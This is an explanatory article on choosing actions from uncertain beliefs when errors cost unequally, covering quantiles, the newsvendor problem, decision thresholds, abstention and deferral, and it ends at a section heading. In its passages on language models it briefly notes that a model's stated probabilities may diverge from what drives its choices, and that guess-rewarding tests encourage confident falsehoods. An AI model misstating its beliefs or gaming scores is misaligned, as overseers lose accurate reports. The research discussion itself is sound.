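# Turning an AI system's uncertain beliefs into actions when one kind of error costs more than the other

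## Why is a best estimate not yet a decision?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. It separates how likely each possible state of the world is from how good or bad each action would be in that state. Computer systems now supply many estimates of the first kind. Forecasting software estimates next month's demand, a diagnostic program estimates the chance of a disease, and a language model (a program that replies to text with text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) will put a probability on almost anything. A person or the system itself must then act, but the estimate alone does not determine which action to choose. This matters most when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other.

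A traveller is deciding how long to allow for the drive to the airport, which takes an hour on average. If slow days are about as common as fast ones and the traveller allows exactly an hour, they will be late about half the time, even if the estimate is accurate. Arriving ten minutes late may mean missing the flight, which is much worse than a short wait after arriving ten minutes early.

In an example from *Travel Time Reliability*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, a trip takes 20 minutes on average, but a driver who wants to be on time 95 percent of the time should allow 28. Traffic engineers build this aversion to lateness into their models. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) generally gives a minute of lateness more weight than a minute of earliness, and in one example twice as much.

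### Belief, action, outcome and loss

Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out the standard parts of such a problem: an unknown outcome, here how long the drive will take; a belief about it, expressed as a probability for each possible outcome; a set of actions, here the number of minutes to allow; and a loss function, which specifies how bad each action would be under each possible outcome. The loss is asymmetric when an error in one direction is worse than an error of the same size in the other.

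Suppose the traveller's belief comes from twenty earlier drives, and that the next drive is equally likely to resemble any of them.

| Length of drive (minutes) | Drives out of 20 | Share of drives this long or shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 30% |
| 50 | 5 | 55% |
| 60 | 4 | 75% |
| 70 | 3 | 90% |
| 100 | 2 | 100% |

Several numbers could describe the "typical" drive. The mode, or most common value, is 40 minutes. The median, which splits the drives into a shorter and a longer half, is 50. The mean, or average, is 57 because the two very long drives raise it. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the median is the 0.5 quantile. For a short list like this one, the usual convention is to take the smallest value with at least that share of the drives at or below it, so the 0.9 quantile is 70 minutes.

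The figures of 40, 50, 57 and 70 minutes are all correct descriptions of the same belief, but a traveller who allows 40 minutes is late on 14 of the 20 drives. One who allows 50 or 57 minutes is late on nine, and one who allows 70 is late on two.

The mean, the median, the mode and other quantiles are each the best answer under some loss function. The mean is best if the cost grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the error, and the mode if only an exact hit counts. A quantile other than the median is best when each unit of error costs more in one direction than in the other. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) applies the first three results to language models that produce numbers. Such a model assigns probabilities to many possible numbers, and somebody still has to decide which summary of them to use.

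### The action with the lowest expected loss

The usual rule for getting from a belief to an action is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. To find the expected loss of an action, multiply its cost under each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

expected loss of action *a* = sum over all outcomes *y* of P(*y*) × L(*a*, *y*)

Here P is the belief and L is the loss function. The next table applies the formula to the twenty drives under three loss functions, with losses in arbitrary units. In the first, each minute of waiting adds 1 to the loss and each minute of lateness adds 5. In the second, waiting adds 5 a minute and lateness adds 1, which might suit a driver collecting a patient friend from an airport with expensive parking. In the third, waiting again adds 1 a minute, but the check-in desk closes on time, so any lateness adds a flat 300.

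| Minutes allowed | Lateness costs more per minute | Waiting costs more per minute | Any lateness costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85 | **17** | 210 |
| 50 | 53 | 25 | 138 |
| 57 (the mean) | 41 | 41 | 142 |
| 70 | **31** | 83 | 46 |
| 100 | 43 | 215 | **43** |

The belief is the same in every column, but the best allowance changes from 70 minutes to 40 to 100, and it is never the mean.

Choosing an action requires knowing how much better some outcomes are than others, as well as how they rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 60 percent and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The example uses utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, whereas a loss function measures how bad it is. Being dry without an umbrella is worth 10, being dry but carrying one is worth 5, and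 getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes rank the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 compared with 4 for taking it.

The modern case for the rule rests largely on two works. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between lotteries with known probabilities. They proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped the assumption of known probabilities and derived both the chooser's probabilities and their utilities from a longer list of conditions on preferences. A more practical argument is that over a long run of similar, independent gambles, the average result is very likely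 to come close to the expected one.

Both arguments can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people make many important choices only once or a few times, and that repeated trials are not always independent. Its companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. These objections are weaker for a system that sets thousands of order quantities a year at moderate stakes, though one bad assumption about demand can still make many orders wrong at once.

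### What a request for a "best guess" leaves out

People often ask for a single number without saying what it is for. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Sam Savage (2002) describes a fictional company that sells a perishable antibiotic. The boss wants a demand forecast, the product manager offers a distribution, and the boss replies, "Give me a number!" The manager gives the average, 5,000 units a month, and the company stocks that amount. But the right amount depends on the cost of having a unit left over and the cost of being a unit short, which the boss hasn't asked about.

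One of Savage's real cases is the Red River flood of 1997, when officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned around a forecast that the river would crest at 49 feet. The river rose above 50 feet, breached the dikes and drove 50,000 people from their homes. Building a dike a foot too high wastes some money and labour, which is much less serious than flooding a city because the dike is a foot too low. A forecast of 49 feet doesn't reflect that difference.

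Forecasters use the term "directive", which *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) defines as a description of how to convert probabilistic beliefs into a single forecast. "Report the mean" is a directive, and so is "forecast the event when its probability exceeds a given threshold". Gneiting, quoting the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, argues that without a directive some forecasters may report means, others medians or modes, and still others quantiles that reflect how much worse one kind of error is for them than the other. Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" forecast and then scoring it with "some" error measure is not meaningful.

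The choice of error measure matters in practice because professions use different ones. Gneiting counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of the *Monthly Weather Review* that scored forecasts, and 58 of them used the squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean. In a 2007 survey of forecasting in organisations, 9 percent of respondents used the squared error and 44 percent used the absolute percentage error. The percentage measure penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily than forecasts that are too low. A forecast of 100 when the outcome is 50 counts as a 100 percent error, while a forecast of 50 when the outcome is 100 counts as a 50 percent error. A forecaster judged by that measure has a reason to aim low, whatever a shortage would cost the firm.

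Users widely assume that a single-number forecast is the mean, and they cannot easily work out afterwards what the forecaster had in mind. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015) argues that a record of forecasts and outcomes can help to estimate which summary the forecaster was reporting, but cannot identify the forecaster's loss function, because many different loss functions lead to the same forecast.

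Ideally the loss function would reflect the application, but experts often struggle to put their preferences into numbers or to justify one loss function over another. Partly for this reason, most Bayesian analyses use standard loss functions, according to *The Bayesian Way* (2025). The results are often reasonable when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, because the mean, median and mode are then the same. But if one kind of error does more harm than the other, none of the three is the right choice, even for such a distribution.

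Some software lets the user take some account of which error would be worse. Google's *Specify the traffic model type to use* describes a route service that returns a "best guess" of travel time by default and an optimistic or pessimistic time on request. For a sample trip from Kyoto, the optimistic setting gives about 21 minutes and the pessimistic one about 41. A traveller with a flight to catch would be better off with the pessimistic time. Three settings are still coarse, since the right margin for getting to a meeting may be quite different from the right margin for catching a flight.

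### Asking a language model for a probability and for a choice

When a person asks a language model what to do, the reply usually recommends an action without showing the belief behind it or how harmful each kind of error was assumed to be. Researchers can partly separate the belief from the assumptions about harm by using two separate conversations. In one, they give the model the evidence and ask how likely the event is, without mentioning any action or the harm an error would cause. In the other, they give it the same evidence and ask for a decision.

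Asking for the probability and the choice separately keeps one answer from influencing the other. People who have just stated a probability may adjust their next choice to match it, and an experimenter cannot make them forget it. With a language model, starting a fresh conversation is enough, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The probability a model reports when asked is its elicited belief.

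*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a yes-or-no decision about a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses in the first two semesters. The researchers ask the model for the probability that the student will drop out, and they average five answers because replies vary between runs. In a fresh conversation, they ask it to choose between offering academic support and holding back, and to state the probability again. Comparing the two probabilities shows whether the model's belief changed once the question involved costs.

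Two kinds of error are possible. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to act when the event occurs. In this case, the student gets no support and drops out, at a cost of 1,000. A false alarm, or false positive, is acting when the event does not occur. In this case, the student gets support they did not need, at a cost of 100. The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, which is 10. The decision threshold is the probability above which acting has the lower expected cost. Because a miss costs so much more than a false alarm, the threshold is far below 50 percent. If nobody states the cost of unnecessary support, the evidence can still justify a probability that the student will drop out, but not a decision about whether to offer support.

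A belief elicited from a model is a piece of text, and it may have little to do with what drives the model's choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues note, for instance, that later rounds of training may teach a model to express distorted probabilities. The model could then act on information that its stated probability leaves out.

### Three faults behind a bad decision

A bad decision can come from a wrong belief, from misjudging how bad each error would be, or from choosing an action that does not follow from the two. For example, a traveller who keeps missing flights may wrongly believe that the drive nearly always takes 40 minutes. They may instead know the traffic well but treat a missed flight as a minor nuisance. Or they may be right about both and still allow only 57 minutes because that is the average drive time.

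*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies the failures of agents, which are language models that take actions in an environment. It separates failures in the agent's belief about its current state, in its preferences over outcomes, and in the mechanism that turns both into an action. These failures can produce similar behaviour but need different remedies.

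A medical assistant program that fails to ask a patient an important follow-up question may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may give too much weight to the burden of another question on the patient. Yamin, Tang and colleagues give these as an example of explanations that elicited beliefs could help distinguish. Better-calibrated probabilities, which agree more closely with observed frequencies, would help with overconfidence but would not correct an exaggerated estimate of the burden. To correct that, the designers would have to find out how patients and doctors actually weigh an extra question against a missed diagnosis.

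The program may also fail to ask even when its probability estimate and its weighting of the possible errors both favour asking. More medical knowledge would not fix that. As one remedy for fast models inside agents, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) proposes that the model answer many narrow questions about the situation and that ordinary code, a planner or slower deliberation combine the answers into a decision.

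A bad outcome does not prove that any of these faults is present. A traveller who sensibly allows 70 minutes will still face a 100-minute drive one time in ten. Good outcomes can mislead as well, because two faults may cancel out. Someone who overestimates the traffic and underestimates how bad it is to miss a flight may leave at the right time for years. If they then correct only their traffic estimate, they will start leaving too late.

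## Which estimate or choice has the lowest expected cost?

A traveller with data from twenty past drives can find the best time allowance by calculating the expected loss of every candidate. This method always works, but for several common kinds of loss, a formula gives the right quantile of the belief, or the right probability threshold, directly from the costs. The quantile formula is usually derived using the example of a shopkeeper who must order stock before knowing the demand.

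### Whether to stock one more unit

In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders once, before a short selling season, and cannot reorder. Leftover stock is worth little or nothing, like yesterday's newspapers. Schweitzer and Cachon, in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (2000), give the examples of fashion clothing, special promotions and computers that will soon be obsolete. IBM once overproduced one line of personal computers by $700 million, and in another year made too few of a different line and missed more than $100 million in potential revenue.

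Their own example is a product that sells for 12 francs and is worthless if unsold. Each unit costs the seller 3 francs in one version and 9 in the other. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. Letting demand take any value between 0 and 300 simplifies the algebra and gives the same answers.

Suppose each unit costs 3, and the seller has decided to stock 100 units and is considering one more. The extra unit earns 9 if someone buys it and loses 3 if nobody does. Demand exceeds 100 with probability two thirds, so the extra unit has an expected gain of 6 and an expected loss of 1, and it is worth stocking. Each further unit is less likely to sell. At 225 units, the chance of selling another is one quarter, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 2.25, and the seller should stop.

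To put this generally, let F(*q*) be the probability that demand is no more than *q*. The seller should keep adding units as long as

(1 − F(*q*)) × cost per unit of being too low > F(*q*) × cost per unit of being too high

and should stop at the quantity *q* where

F(*q*) = cost of being too low / (cost of being too low + cost of being too high).

The fraction on the right is the critical fractile. The cost of being too low is the profit missed on each unit short, and the cost of being too high is the money wasted on each unsold unit. With a unit cost of 3, the fractile is 9/12, or 0.75, and the best order is 225. With a unit cost of 9, the fractile drops to 3/12, or 0.25, and the best order drops to 75. If the seller can recover some money on unsold units, the cost of being too high falls and the best order rises.

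Demand falls short of an order *q* with probability *q*/300, and by *q*/2 on average when it does, so the seller expects to sell *q* − *q*²/600 units. Each unit sells for 12, so after paying for the order, the seller expects a profit of 9*q* − *q*²/50 when units cost 3, and 3*q* − *q*²/50 when they cost 9.

| Units ordered | Expected profit, unit cost 3 | Expected profit, unit cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
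| 75 | 562.5 | **112.5** |
| 150 (the mean) | 900 | 0 |
| 225 | **1,012.5** | −337.5 |
| 300 | 900 | −900 |

Ordering the mean gives up 112.5 francs of profit in both versions, which is 11 percent of the possible profit for the cheap product and all of it for the expensive one.

A rough idea of the two costs is enough to get most of the benefit, though, because small mistakes lose little money. In this example, ordering *x* units more or less than the best amount loses *x*²/50 francs, so an error of 15 units loses 4.5 francs. A seller who put the critical fractile at 0.70 instead of 0.75 would order 210 units and lose less than half a percent of the profit.

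Schweitzer and Cachon cite a study in which Fisher and Raman applied the newsvendor method at a fashion manufacturer and raised profits by about 60 percent compared with the managers' unaided decisions. In Schweitzer and Cachon's own experiments, people ordered too close to mean demand.

The formula also explains the traveller's choices. If a minute of lateness is five times as bad as a minute of waiting, the critical fractile is 5/6, or about 83 percent. Allowing 60 minutes covers 75 percent of the past drives and allowing 70 covers 90 percent, so 70 is the best allowance. If waiting is five times as bad as lateness, the fractile is 1/6 and the best allowance is 40 minutes.

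### Pinball loss

Statisticians reach the same rule through a loss function called pinball loss. If *q* is the estimate, *y* the outcome and τ a number between 0 and 1, the loss is

τ × (*y* − *q*) when the outcome is above the estimate, and
(1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) when it is below.

For the seller whose costs are 9 and 3, the loss is 12 times the pinball loss with τ = 0.75. The factor of 12 doesn't change which order is best.

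Raising the estimate *q* slightly adds 1 − τ per unit to the loss if the outcome lies below it and subtracts τ per unit if the outcome lies above. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate (1 − τ) × F(*q*) − τ × (1 − F(*q*)), which simplifies to F(*q*) − τ, as *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) sets out. That rate is zero at the τ-quantile, where the expected loss is lowest. When τ is 0.5, overestimates and underestimates of the same size add equally to the loss, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best estimate is the median.

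An ordinary quantile is the solution to a minimisation problem. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) replaces the single number in that problem with a formula that depends on other variables, so the quantile can differ from case to case. A retailer can use this method to train a forecasting system on pinball loss with τ = 0.75, and the system will then output an order for each day that takes account of the weather or the day of the week. The drawback is that τ builds the retailer's costs into the system, so if the supplier raises its price, the retailer has to train the system again. With a system that outputs a whole distribution, the retailer would only have to choose a new fractile.

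A shop that sells out knows how much it sold, but not how much more it could have sold. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) analyses a loss function that uses sales and past order quantities instead of demand. The slope of its expected value is the slope of the expected pinball loss multiplied by the probability that the past order was larger than the estimate. Both expected losses are therefore lowest at the same estimate, provided some past orders were larger than it. If a shop has never ordered more than 150 units, the slope is zero above 150, and the shop cannot tell from its records whether ordering 225 would be better.

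### Squared loss, expectiles and LINEX loss

With pinball loss, the tenth unit of shortfall adds as much loss as the first. Large errors are often disproportionately bad, and squared loss, (*q* − *y*)², is the simplest way to represent that. The derivative of its expected value with respect to the estimate *q* is twice the difference between *q* and the mean of *y*, so the mean minimizes expected squared loss.

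Squared loss can also penalize errors on one side more than the other. If the squared error is multiplied by τ when the outcome is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below, the best estimate is an expectile. An expectile balances the weighted average size of the errors on each side, while a quantile balances only their weighted frequency. For uniform demand between 0 and 300 and τ = 0.75, the expectile is about 190 and the quantile is 225. The best order therefore depends on whether the cost grows with the error or with its square, as well as on how much worse shortages are than surpluses.

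LINEX loss, short for linear-exponential, describes costs that grow roughly in a straight line in one direction and explode in the other. The economist Hal Varian introduced it in 1975 in work on real estate assessment. If *e* is the outcome minus the estimate, so that a positive *e* is a shortage, the loss is

*b* × (exp(*ae*) − *ae* − 1)

where *b* sets the scale and *a* sets how lopsided the loss is. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 1, a shortage of 20 units costs about twice as much as a surplus of 20, and a shortage of 60 costs about eight times as much as a surplus of 60. No single cost ratio describes such a loss.

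The expected loss is lowest when the average of exp(*ae*) equals 1. If the belief is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, this happens at

best estimate = mean + (*a*/2) × variance.

*Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) derives the same result but defines the error as the estimate minus the outcome, so it subtracts the shift from the mean.

Suppose the mean is 150 units and the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 20. With *a* = 0.05, the best estimate is 10 units above the mean. If the standard deviation doubles to 40, this margin rises to 40 units. With pinball loss and τ = 0.75, the margin only doubles, from about 13 units to 27. In both cases, choosing well requires knowing how uncertain the belief is, as well as the mean and the costs.

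This is a problem for the common practice of adding a fixed safety margin. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969), Granger observed that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. He proposed adding a constant to the forecast, which he described as useful but not optimal. In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1997), Christoffersen and Diebold pointed out that uncertainty in economic and financial data varies over time, and that the best margin varies with it. Their formulas give the following expected LINEX losses for *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 1, where the fixed margin is 10 units, the best margin for a standard deviation of 20.

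| Standard deviation of the belief | Forecast the mean | Add a fixed margin of 10 | Add the best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.19 | **0.125** |
| 20 | 0.65 | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| 40 | 6.39 | 3.98 | **2.00** |

In calm periods the fixed margin does worse than no margin at all, and in turbulent ones it is far too small.

A forecaster who follows these rules will err in one direction more often than the other. Zellner's paper disputed the inference, common among economists, that such a pattern is evidence of irrationality. One survey of economic forecasters had found that almost all of them underestimated inflation and most overestimated growth. Zellner replied that they might have been minimising a lopsided loss, although the errors alone could not show whether they were. Likewise, one-sided errors alone cannot show whether an automated forecaster is irrational or is minimising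 such a loss.

### Why forecasters need to know the loss in advance

Gneiting compares forecasters who don't know how their errors will be scored with one who does, using a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean for the day. The "optimist" forecasts 5 every day, and the "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. "Mr. Bayes" has the same knowledge as the statistician but also knows which error measure will apply, and chooses each forecast to suit it. In the table, the percentage error is the error divided by the outcome, the relative error is the error divided by the forecast, and lower scores are better.

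| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | **5.07** | **0.86** | **1.00** | **0.75** |

The statistician scores worse than a forecaster who knows nothing on three of the four measures. No one scores better than Mr. Bayes on any measure, because he uses the same belief to make a different forecast for each: the mean for squared error, a little under half the mean for absolute error, almost zero for percentage error and more than twice the mean for relative error.

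Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either disclose the loss function beforehand or name the summary they want, such as the mean or the 0.9 quantile. If they name a summary, they must also score the forecast with an error measure that is lowest, on average, for a forecaster who reports that summary honestly. Some summaries have no such measure, including conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst few percent of outcomes, which is popular in finance. A bank that asks two forecasters for that figure therefore can't compare them with an error measure of this kind.

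### Yes-or-no choices

Many decisions offer only two options, such as whether to support a student, issue a flood warning or block a payment. Suppose the event has probability *p* and correct choices cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is better when *p* is above

decision threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

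Dividing through by the cost of a false alarm simplifies the threshold to 1 / (1 + cost ratio). For the student at risk of dropping out, where the cost ratio is 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. It is 50 percent if the two errors cost the same, and about 1 percent if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.

The threshold and the critical fractile come from the same comparison. Stocking the 225th unit is a yes-or-no choice in which a false alarm is a leftover unit and a miss is a lost sale. If a leftover unit costs 3 and a lost sale costs 9, the seller should stock the unit when it has at least a 25 percent chance of selling, which is the same as ordering up to the 0.75 quantile.

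Elkan (2001) stresses in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best action can be one that suits the less likely state of the world. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, gains 2 percent of the amount by approving a legitimate payment and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. A single threshold would then be wrong for most payments, because the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 40 percent, a $100 payment if it exceeds about 15 percent and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds about 4 percent.

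Correct choices often have costs too. Meteorologists use a cost-loss model in which a precaution costs C whether or not the bad weather arrives, and unprotected bad weather costs L. The threshold in that model is C/L, which is consistent with the earlier rule. An unnecessary precaution costs C extra, while failing to take a necessary one costs only L − C extra, because the precaution would itself have cost C. The threshold is therefore C/(C + L − C), or C/L. With the first set of values, the walker takes the umbrella because the 60 percent chance of rain is above the threshold of 5/10, or 50 percent. With the second set, the walker leaves it because 60 percent is below the threshold of 4/6, or 67 percent.

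The decision therefore depends on how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one in each state of the world. Elkan shows that the four numbers in a two-by-two cost table affect the decision only through one quantity, the cost ratio. A user only needs to estimate this ratio, for example by saying that a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The full table still matters for calculating totals. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan data whose cost table puts rejecting a good customer at 1, accepting a bad one at 5 and both correct decisions at 0. Rejecting an applicant leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so a table of cash flows should give both kinds of rejection the same value. Under either table, the bank should reject anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default, so the mistake doesn't change individual decisions,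 but it does distort totals. When Elkan compares two groups of four customers, the bank's assets differ by 8 units, but the faulty table gives a difference of 6.

Standard learning programs maximize the number of correct answers, which amounts to a threshold of 50 percent. Engineers often correct for this by changing the mix of training examples. For instance, they could get the 9 percent threshold for student support by keeping only a tenth of the students who did not drop out. Elkan finds that changing the mix has little effect on two common kinds of program, and recommends training on the data as they are and then applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. This also keeps the belief separate from the costs, so a change in one does not require relearning the other.

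### Answering or abstaining

A system that answers questions has a similar choice between answering and abstaining, which means giving no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If the system is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − λ(1 − *p*). This is above zero when *p* exceeds

λ / (1 + λ).

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses this rule to test language models. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. The threshold rises to 75 percent for a penalty of 3 points and to 90 percent for a penalty of 9.

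The expected loss from ignoring the threshold is (1 + λ) times the distance between *p* and the threshold. When the penalty λ is 9, a system that answers while 70 percent sure has an expected loss of 2 points. At 89 percent, the expected loss is only a tenth of a point, so it is most important to avoid answering when *p* is far below the threshold.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores the same choice differently. A right answer earns 1 − τ points and a wrong one loses τ, so the threshold is τ. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, equivalent to a penalty of about 5.7 in the other version. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits the general idea to work by Chow in 1970.

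When wrong answers carry no penalty, λ and the threshold are both zero, so a system should always guess to maximize its expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models are graded this way, and that this helps explain why models still produce plausible falsehoods. They propose changing how the main existing tests are scored.

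Outside a test, abstaining usually has a downside, because a person who gets no answer has to look elsewhere or go without. If abstaining loses *k* points, the threshold for answering falls to (λ − *k*)/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and 1 for no answer, the system should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, instead of 75 percent.

### Passing the decision to someone else

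Deferring means handing the decision to a reviewer, such as a doctor or a fraud investigator. Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and deferring costs 0.5 because it takes the reviewer's time. For now, assume the reviewer always decides correctly.

| Probability of the event | Hold back | Act | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | **0.30** | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 9% | 0.90 | 0.91 | **0.50** |
| 30% | 3.00 | 0.70 | **0.50** |
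| 60% | 6.00 | **0.40** | 0.50 |

Deferring beats holding back when 10*p* is more than 0.5, and it beats acting when 1 − *p* is more than 0.5, so the system should defer when *p* is between 5 and 50 percent. Without a reviewer, the system would act above about 9 percent. Most of the cases it defers are therefore ones in which it would otherwise have acted, and the reviewer's main benefit is to prevent false alarms. If deferring cost more than about 0.91, it would not be worthwhile at any probability.

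*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the case in which both errors cost 1 and deferring costs *c*. The system should defer when the probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, or between 20 and 80 percent if *c* is 0.2. It doesn't need an exact probability to apply this rule, since any value above 80 percent, whether 88 or 96, leads to the same choice.

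The cost of deferring should include the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer in the first example misses one event in ten, the expected cost of deferring rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + *p*, and deferring is best only when *p* is between about 6 and 25 percent. A system designed on the assumption of a perfect reviewer would defer many cases that it should have acted on itself.

### Non-linear costs, risk aversion and limited capacity

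The critical fractile assumes that each unit of error in a given direction adds the same loss. The traveller's loss doesn't fit this assumption because it is a flat 300 for any lateness. Extending the allowance from 70 minutes to 100 adds 27 to the expected loss through extra waiting but removes 30 by making lateness less likely. The extension is therefore worthwhile, which no ratio of per-minute losses would have shown. When losses are irregular like this, computing the expected loss of each candidate is the dependable method.

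A quantile can remain the best estimate even when the cost is not linear in the error. Gneiting reports that this holds if the cost depends on the difference between some increasing function of the estimate and the same function of the outcome. If that function is a logarithm, for instance, being out by a factor of two has the same cost for a small order as for a large one.

The formulas also assume the decision-maker cares only about the average cost. A risk-averse seller, for whom each extra franc matters less than the one before, orders less than the quantity with the highest expected profit. According to Schweitzer and Cachon, a loss-averse seller, for whom a franc lost counts for more than a franc gained, also orders less. In their model, unsold stock can cause an actual loss, while a shortage only limits the profit, so caution means ordering less. For the traveller, whose worst outcome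 is a missed flight, caution would mean allowing more time.

Other concerns can be added to the formula as costs. If turning a customer away costs the shop 3 francs in goodwill on top of the lost profit, the critical fractile for the product with a unit cost of 9 rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the best order rises from 75 to 120. A dislike of waste adds to the cost of each unsold unit, which lowers the best order.

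When decisions share a limited capacity, the best choice for each depends on the others. Suppose the seller stocks both the cheap and the expensive product, and the best separate orders add up to 300 units, but the shelf holds only 200. The best division is 175 of the cheap product and 25 of the expensive one, because one more unit of either would then add the same expected profit, 2 francs. The shortage of space has the same effect on the orders as raising each product's unit cost by 2 francs. Cutting both orders by a third, to 150 and 50, would give an expected profit of 1,000 francs instead of 1,025.

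The same applies to yes-or-no choices. If 80 students are above the 9 percent threshold but a college can support only 50, it should choose the 50 most likely to drop out, if the costs are the same for every student. If the costs differ, it should rank the students by the expected saving from supporting each one.

### When the mean is the right answer

The mean is best under squared loss and the wider family of losses known as Bregman functions. Squared loss is the only one of them, apart from changes of scale, that depends solely on the difference between the estimate and the outcome. The mean is also best under many other losses if both the loss and the belief are symmetric and the belief has a single peak. For example, the newsvendor should order the mean of 150 if each unit costs 6, because a leftover unit and a lost sale then cost the same. Outside such cases, there is no general reason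 to prefer the mean. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, calls the class of situations in which the mean is optimal "very limited" and concludes that forecasters should generally supply the whole distribution.

Means are also the right estimates to pass on when somebody will add the forecasts together. Suppose 100 shops sell the cheap product, with independent demand between 0 and 300 units in each. If every shop holds its own stock, each should order 225 units, for a total of 22,500. A central warehouse that can send stock to any shop should hold only about 15,600 units, the 0.75 quantile of total demand. Total demand is much more predictable because high demand in some shops offsets low demand in others. A planner who added up the shops' orders would overstock the warehouse by almost 7,000 units. Adding up the shops' mean demands gives the correct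 mean for the total, 15,000, as a starting point.

Averaging is also the right way to combine equally credible probabilities of a single event. Suppose three equally credible simulations put the chance of a flood at 2, 2 and 29 percent, which average to 11 percent. If a missed flood is ten times as costly as a needless warning, the authorities should issue a warning whenever the probability is above about 9 percent, so they should issue one here. If they instead applied that threshold to each simulation separately and took a majority vote, they would not issue a warning.

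## What if the system's probabilities are wrong?

The critical fractile and the decision threshold give the action with the lowest expected loss only if the probabilities that go into them are right. Errors in those probabilities are more likely to matter when one kind of error is much worse than the other, because the choice then depends on the tails of the distribution, where there are few past cases, rather than the middle, where there are many. In the traveller's record of twenty drives, two took 100 minutes, so the 0.95 quantile is 100. If one of those two had taken 70 minutes, the 0.95 quantile would have dropped to 70, while the median would have stayed at 50 and the mean would have dropped only from 57 to 55.5.

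### How an overconfident forecast misplaces the tail

Suppose a shop's daily demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 150 units and a standard deviation of 40. A forecasting system gets the mean right but puts the standard deviation at 20.

| Critical fractile | Order based on the forecast | Best order | Intended chance of running out | Actual chance of running out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 150 | 150 | 50% | 50% |
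| 0.75 | 163 | 177 | 25% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 183 | 216 | 5% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 197 | 243 | 1% | 12% |

If shortages and surpluses cost the same, the mistake does no harm. But if a unit short costs 19 times as much as a unit left over (a fractile of 0.95), the mistake raises the shop's expected cost by about 50 percent. If the system were instead too cautious and put the standard deviation at 80, the shop would order 282 units, and its expected cost would be about 60 percent too high.

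Small probabilities matter in the same way for yes-or-no choices. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 1 percent. A system that reports 0.5 percent when the real frequency is 3 percent is off by only 2.5 percentage points, but that error leads to the wrong choice.

### How often stated ranges contain the truth

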